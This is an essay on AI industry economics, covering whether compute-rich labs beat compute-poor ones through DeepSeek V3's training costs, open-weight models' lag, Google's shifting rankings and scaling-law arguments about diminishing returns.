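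At around 300 simultaneous requests, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding users to a batch no longer makes each answer much cheaper. Batching therefore gives Google less of an advantage over a company with steady traffic than it gives that company over a hobbyist.

LoRA also makes it easier to serve many fine-tuned models on shared hardware, as Patel and Nishball wanted the underdogs to do. If a hundred customers each had a fully fine-tuned model, the operator would need a hundred 14 GB copies and couldn't process their requests together. With LoRA, they can all share one copy of the original model, and each needs only about 140 MB of added parameters.

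Speculative decoding is useful to operators with few users because it uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When reading memory is the bottleneck, checking five tokens takes little longer than producing one.

### The replies in 2023

Some replies accepted that the GPU-poor could not train large models and suggested other things they could do. Rickard suggested running small models on customers' own devices, which uses none of the startup's server time and keeps data private. He also proposed software for particular industries and "thin wrappers", products that send each request to the cheapest model supplier. He thought GPU-poor startups might be better placed than their GPU-rich rivals within a few quarters.

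The hosts of Latent Space saw opportunities in tailoring general open models to particular customers and in better data. They expected data, rather than GPUs, to be the key to differentiation. Their example was Mistral, which had built a good small model with relatively little computation by improving its training data.

Neither reply contradicts Patel and Nishball's view of training. The more direct challenge came from China.

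### Was DeepSeek GPU-poor?

DeepSeek is an AI lab that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, closely follows the SemiAnalysis advice. V3 is a mixture of experts trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and it learned to predict several tokens at once, which helps with speculative decoding. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $5.576 million.

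The low figure caused a panic in the stock market the following month, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on V3. Many people doubted it, but it is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses only 37 billion for each token, so the rule of thumb gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about an eighteenth of what a dense model of the same size would need. Epoch AI thought the reported GPU-hours were, if anything, high for such a model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar total by a different route and predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours.

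More importantly, the figure excludes earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek itself noted. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared citing it to quoting the price of one part as the cost of a whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including some 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, and that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That is almost 300 times the reported cost of the run, but it is the purchase price of the whole fleet, while the run's cost is two months' rent on a small part of it.

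If this estimate is roughly right, DeepSeek was GPU-rich by the 2023 definition. Its H100s and H800s alone reached the threshold of 20,000, and High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021. With about 150 employees, DeepSeek also had well over a hundred of these chips per person. It was poor only compared with leaders such as OpenAI, whose data centers had enough power for roughly 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024.

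The final run was still small. Together's 4,424 H100s could have completed it in about 26 days in 2023 if the company had known how. DeepSeek spent months of staff time and many GPU-hours developing just one of V3's main innovations, a way to shrink the model's stored record of each conversation. A firm with 2,000 GPUs could repeat the published method but would have struggled to discover it. Patel and colleagues also believed that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models, in which case DeepSeek also benefited from OpenAI's compute.

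V3's design doesn't help everyone who is short of hardware, because a mixture of experts suits a busy cloud company better than a hobbyist. It saves arithmetic, but the operator still has to keep all 671 billion parameters in memory, and at one byte each they wouldn't fit on eight H100s. If each token uses one parameter in 18, the operator also needs very roughly 18 times as many simultaneous requests, or several thousand, to use the chips as fully as with a dense model. *The economics of speculative decoding* describes a related "expert tax". Tokens guessed in advance may need different experts, so checking them means reading more memory. Patel and Nishball's two main technical recommendations therefore partly conflict.

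### How far behind are open-weight models?

By December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

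The lag has gone up and down. By Raschka's figures, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came even closer on a different Artificial Analysis index. At its launch in October, it scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It cost half as much per token as Opus but used 150 million tokens to complete the tests, against a median of 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

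Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The difference matters because developers can train a model on material that resembles a public test. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their own set of benchmarks. The real lag for demanding work is therefore probably longer than three months, even without counting the closed labs' unreleased models.

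SemiAnalysis changed its mind about how long others take to match a leading model. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the delay to grow as labs learned to scale up reasoning. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues, including Patel, found that the delay had roughly halved with each new type of model. Open developers took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the analysts treat as the start of the era of AI agents. Projecting this trend further is risky because there are only three eras to compare.

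A short lag is good news for open models, but some of their developers, such as Amazon, are not GPU-poor. Moonshot is a better example of a developer competing with less compute. Its Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored almost as high as OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that GPT-5 took eleven times as much, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. At the chip speed in the Llama 2 example, renting chips for a run the size of Kimi K2.5's would cost about $14 million. A well-funded startup can pay that, but very few university groups can.

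Most people can't run the resulting model either. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Anyone can download the model, but most users will have to pay a company that owns or rents enough GPUs to run it.

### Businesses built on other people's models

Patel and Nishball predicted that Hugging Face and Together would be "left in the dust". They reasoned that the two companies needed a base model no more than one generation behind the best to fine-tune for customers, but that the few hundred million dollars the companies had raised could not pay to train one. They expected customers to use Nvidia's own cloud service instead. They thought Databricks might catch up if it spent about $1.3 billion on hardware, as much as it had paid for MosaicML.

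Databricks did train a large model, DBRX, which it released in March 2024. DBRX was a mixture of experts trained on 12 trillion tokens with 3,072 H100s, much as the post had recommended. Meta's Llama 3 overtook it within weeks, and Databricks later sold access to models from other developers, including Anthropic. This did not visibly hurt its business. In December 2025 the company reported annualized revenue of more than $4.8 billion, over $1 billion of it from AI products.

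Together chose to get more hardware. In November 2024 it announced plans for a cluster of 36,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, which would be enough on its own to pass the 2023 threshold. Hugging Face has stayed closest to the forecast, training small models and never becoming a major seller of compute. But developers such as Moonshot still publish their weights on its platform, which fits Rickard's praise of it as a one-stop shop for models.

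The forecast was wrong mainly because it assumed that a company must train its own base model. Meta, and later several Chinese labs, released good base models for free. Fireworks, which like Together runs open models for paying customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. According to Cloutier and colleagues, that was twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March.

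High volume doesn't necessarily bring high revenue, however, and the most valuable work still goes to the frontier labs. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue since it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. According to the newsletter Interconnects, closed models make new tasks possible and open models then make those tasks cheap. Its article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation, where a company runs the same task many times and cares about the price.

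Companies that build on open models also depend on someone else's decision to release them. In April 2026, Meta offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Developers, who had depended almost entirely on Meta in 2023, could by then use Chinese open models instead. By October, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) again listed Meta's Muse family among open-weight models.

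## Does the developer with the most compute win?

The developers with the most compute have mostly stayed near the top of the field, but their ranking changes too quickly to be explained by compute alone. Google is the best test case because Patel and Nishball called it the most compute-rich firm in the world in 2023 and forecast how much larger its training runs would become than GPT-4's. Since then, Google has trailed OpenAI, caught up with the best developers, dropped out of the leading group, and then briefly returned to first place.

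### The forecast for Google

Patel and Nishball expected Google to exceed GPT-4's pre-training computation fivefold by the end of 2023 and twentyfold by the end of 2024. (Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) If GPT-4 used 20,000 A100s, as Patel estimated, a run twenty times as large would need 400,000 A100s, or about 125,000 H100s, for the same length of time. They also implied that Google would take the lead, mostly through a title in which Gemini eats the world. In the text, they left open whether Google had "the stomach" to release such models without weakening them.

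Google has not published how much computation it used to train Gemini, so outsiders can't check the multiples directly. If it did have five times GPT-4's compute, that didn't give it a clear lead. When Google introduced the first Gemini in December 2023, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks, but the public couldn't use that version until February 2024. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) describes a "tentative debut" followed by a backlash over inaccurate and ahistorical output, and Google admitted that it had "missed the mark".

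Google came closer to the implied forecast almost two years late, when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and delayed its advertising plans to put more people and money into ChatGPT. In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) credited Google's infrastructure. Google had trained Gemini 3 entirely on its own TPUs, while OpenAI had not completed and widely deployed a full-scale pre-training run for a new frontier model since May 2024.

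But that month's ranking doesn't follow compute very closely. Patel and colleagues named Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the two best models in the world. By Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, Anthropic used less compute than Google DeepMind, and OpenAI, which was in an emergency, used the most.

### SemiAnalysis gives up on Gemini

Nine months later SemiAnalysis reversed its view. On 5 August 2026 Google replaced the leadership of DeepMind. Co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day work, and Jeff Dean, who had started the TPU program, left with three other senior researchers to found a startup. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, responded that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of having the best model again "have dropped to zero". They ranked Gemini eighth or ninth, using Artificial Analysis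 data, and did not expect Gemini 4 to help.

Artificial Analysis' own rankings contradicted this within three months. On 30 September, its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the first Gemini 4 model a score of 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Argon's successor, Carbon, first with 59 on a revised version of the index. Carbon led on four of the index's nine tests but not in coding or office-style knowledge work, and only selected users could try it. By 18 November, Google had publicly released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave it a score of 61 and ranked it third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 also led the index that Raschka used in early December.

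The August verdict was therefore wrong by its own measure. The accompanying prediction was that Meta and SpaceXAI would probably pass Google in model quality by the end of 2026, and by mid-November neither had done so on the main index. But Google wasn't dominant either, though one would expect it to be if having the most chips decided the matter. A firm's stock of chips changes slowly, and Google went from first to about eighth and back in less than a year, so something else must have caused most of that movement.

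### Chips owned and chips assigned to research

Kan and colleagues attributed Google's decline to departing talent, weak conviction and the sale of its compute to rivals. Many of Gemini's best specialists in reinforcement learning had left. Google's managers were slow and cautious, and had held back a chatbot for a year before ChatGPT appeared. Google was also selling directly to Anthropic more than 20% of all TPUs due to ship from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027, and had committed to rent hundreds of thousands more to Anthropic and Meta. The contracts were long, so DeepMind couldn't take the chips back if it needed them.

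Google has a financial reason to do this. Kan and colleagues estimated Gemini's annualized revenue at $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026. They expected Google's cloud division to be bringing in about $200 billion a year by the end of 2027 from selling TPUs and serving outside AI customers.

The timing of Gemini's decline does not fit well with TPU sales as the cause. Gemini fell behind in the first half of 2026, before most of those chips were due to ship, and recovered after shipments began. Earlier rentals may have hurt, since the agreement Anthropic and Google announced in October 2025 already covered a million TPUs, of which Patel and colleagues estimated that Google would rent out 600,000. Google also struggled to put its chips to work, mainly because it lacked electrical power, and it could take three years to sign a contract with a new data-center supplier. It is hard to tell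 from Gemini 4's success how much the departures hurt Google, because the people who left in August may have done much of the work on the model.

If the explanation is even partly right, it refines the compute thesis rather than refuting it. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about a third of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used the most compute then, and they also held the top three places in November 2026, though in a different order. Meta and SpaceXAI, which used less, ranked lower. This version of the thesis is close to what Patel and Nishball originally meant, since they stressed compute per researcher in 2023.

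It is also much harder to test. The compute estimates for the top three developers overlap, and they include chips that serve customers as well as chips for research. Compute helps a lab build a popular model, but a popular model also earns the lab money to rent more hardware. And if analysts can explain every GPU-rich lab that falls behind by saying that it gave its researchers too few chips, the thesis predicts nothing until someone publishes how many chips those researchers had.

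### Meta, xAI and the unused servers

Meta's results are harder to explain by how it allocated its compute. Patel and Nishball expected Meta to have the second-most H100s in the world, and it had no cloud business competing for them. Yet Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Meta then rebuilt its AI effort as Meta Superintelligence Labs, hiring from OpenAI and putting Alexandr Wang in charge.

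That brought Meta back into contention but not into the lead. In late October 2026, its Muse Wonder model scored 1,659 on Artificial Analysis's test of knowledge work. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,609, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the far smaller Moonshot, scored 1,678. The scores are Elo ratings, as used in chess. Under the usual formula, a 19-point lead means that Kimi would win about 53% of direct comparisons with Muse Wonder, so the two models were nearly equal. Meta had enough money and chips to replace its team and try again after a failure, which few GPU-poor firms could do.

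xAI shows compute moving toward the labs that can use it. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, compares the company to a real estate investment trust, a business that lives on rent, because it was letting capacity to Google as well as Anthropic. Anthropic had so little to spare that it made subscribers use up their allowances faster during busy hours. Kan and colleagues praised Meta and SpaceX for renting out spare capacity on terms that let them reclaim it for research. Even so, xAI built one of the largest clusters in the world and then rented it to a lab with better models.

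Startups trying to resell rented server capacity had the opposite problem to Anthropic's. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that one well-known startup had begun reselling capacity, although its main AI business was bringing in tens of millions of dollars a month. One broker expected AI firms to rent out their GPUs whenever they weren't training a model. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the wider market. The evidence of reselling is a handful of remarks from brokers and is a poor guide to the leading labs, but it suggests that some startups ran out of customers or promising experiments before they had used all their chips.

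### Diminishing returns

The most developed theoretical argument against the compute thesis is a model by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. It starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that relates a model's loss to its training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. With C as the compute in FLOP, the formula is

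loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute brings a language model's loss below 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less.

The model then compares two developers who both start with a $1,000 training run of about 10²⁰ FLOP. The "meek" one spends $1,000 every year. Its effective compute still grows 3.9-fold a year, because hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper and better algorithms make each FLOP worth 2.8 times as much. The rich one enjoys the same progress and also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

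| Year | Rich developer's spending per run | Meek loss | Rich loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, although the difference in spending keeps growing. The spending in the last row is impossible, since $110 trillion is roughly what the whole world produces in a year. But the result doesn't depend on it, because if the rich developer stops increasing its budget, the meek one still catches up through shared progress.

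Even in this model, the developer with more compute has the better AI every year, though the model implies that its lead will become small. The evidence for convergence is also mixed. The gap between the best models and those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens shrank, as expected. But compute-rich firms make many of the cheap models, so this comparison measures the price of using AI more than the cost of competing with Google. When the researchers compared open models by size, the gap looked constant or growing.

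Whether a small gap in loss matters depends on what customers need. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, proved that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100. On a measure with no maximum, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The length of task a model can complete grows too fast to meet this condition.

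Suppose a small developer cuts its model's error rate from 10% to 1% while a large developer cuts its model's from 1% to 0.01%. The gap in test scores shrinks from nine percentage points to about one, but the small developer's model goes from making ten times as many mistakes as the large developer's to making a hundred times as many. On a 100-step job where any mistake spoils the result, the small developer's model would succeed 37% of the time and the large developer's 99%. Diminishing returns therefore help smaller developers most on tasks where an adequate answer is enough.

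### Better methods instead of more chips

Sara Hooker makes a more empirical case. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) linked her objection to legal compute thresholds to the question of whether bigger is always better, and her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that it isn't. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, and finds a similar trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

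The gap in compute was smaller than the gap in parameters, because Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the six-FLOP rule, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 3.8 × 10²⁴, so Llama beat Falcon with 4% of the parameters and 19% of the compute. Better methods still produced a gain. But Llama 3 came out seven months later, from one of the most compute-rich companies in the world. The comparison shows that a newer small model can beat an older large one, but it doesn't show that a GPU-poor developer can beat a GPU-rich one at the same moment.

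Larger pre-training runs have disappointed too. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 strengthened doubts about scaling. But according to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from later training, mostly by using more compute for reinforcement learning. Compute still mattered, but a forecast based only on pre-training FLOP, like the one for Google, would have left out the main source of these gains.

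By 2026 Patel placed less emphasis on the number of chips. In Sequoia's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast interview, he said that the largest gains come from designing the model, the software and the chip together. He said that Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation ran DeepSeek's models about 30 times as efficiently as the H100's generation, but that changes to the models had contributed even more over the same three years. He used hypothetical numbers to illustrate the benefit of joint design, saying that a separate twofold improvement in each of the three layers would give an eightfold gain, while designing them together could give a hundredfold gain.

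Co-design helps explain how DeepSeek did so much with its hardware. DeepSeek shaped parts of its V3 model to fit Nvidia's chips, and the same model runs badly on TPUs. Co-design should favor Google most, because Google designs its own chips, software and models. But Google still ranked third, which suggests that co-design can't explain the order among the leaders any better than compute can.

### Gains that appear only at scale

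The classic argument for compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton. He observed that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, methods built on human knowledge eventually lost to general methods that used more computation. His claim is about methods over decades, and it relies on computation getting cheaper for everyone. It gives a developer good reason to choose methods that scale, but it doesn't predict which of several developers using such methods will win.

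Experiments published in 2025 support the GPU-rich side of the debate more directly. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of those gains by removing well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

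Today's language models use a design called the transformer, which replaced the older LSTM. Unlike the other changes, this one brought an advantage that grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets put the transformer's advantage at about 350 times. The switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of the gains the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. At the small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, total algorithmic progress over a decade might have been only twentyfold.

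This undermines the assumption in *Meek Models*, which has the same lead author, that both developers get the full 2.8-fold algorithmic gain every year. If the meek developer's algorithms improve only twentyfold in ten years, the gap in year ten of the table is about 0.30 instead of 0.09. That correction is too large, because the twentyfold figure applies to runs ten thousand times smaller than a $1,000 run. The gap still shrinks eventually, but much more slowly.

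However, the study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, about 1/2,400 of Llama 2's largest version, and small errors in the slope of the trend would change the result greatly. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning. And because the transformer is public, its advantage at scale favors the GPU-rich over the GPU-poor, but doesn't give Google an edge over Anthropic.

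*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that favor large scale because their budgets were growing. With less compute, they might have looked for methods that suit small budgets. Data may also account for much of the progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), a small-scale experiment, compared model designs and training data from 2019 with recent ones and found that the newer data contributed more than the newer designs. Smaller developers can share in that progress only if someone publishes good datasets, and labs can keep their best data to themselves.
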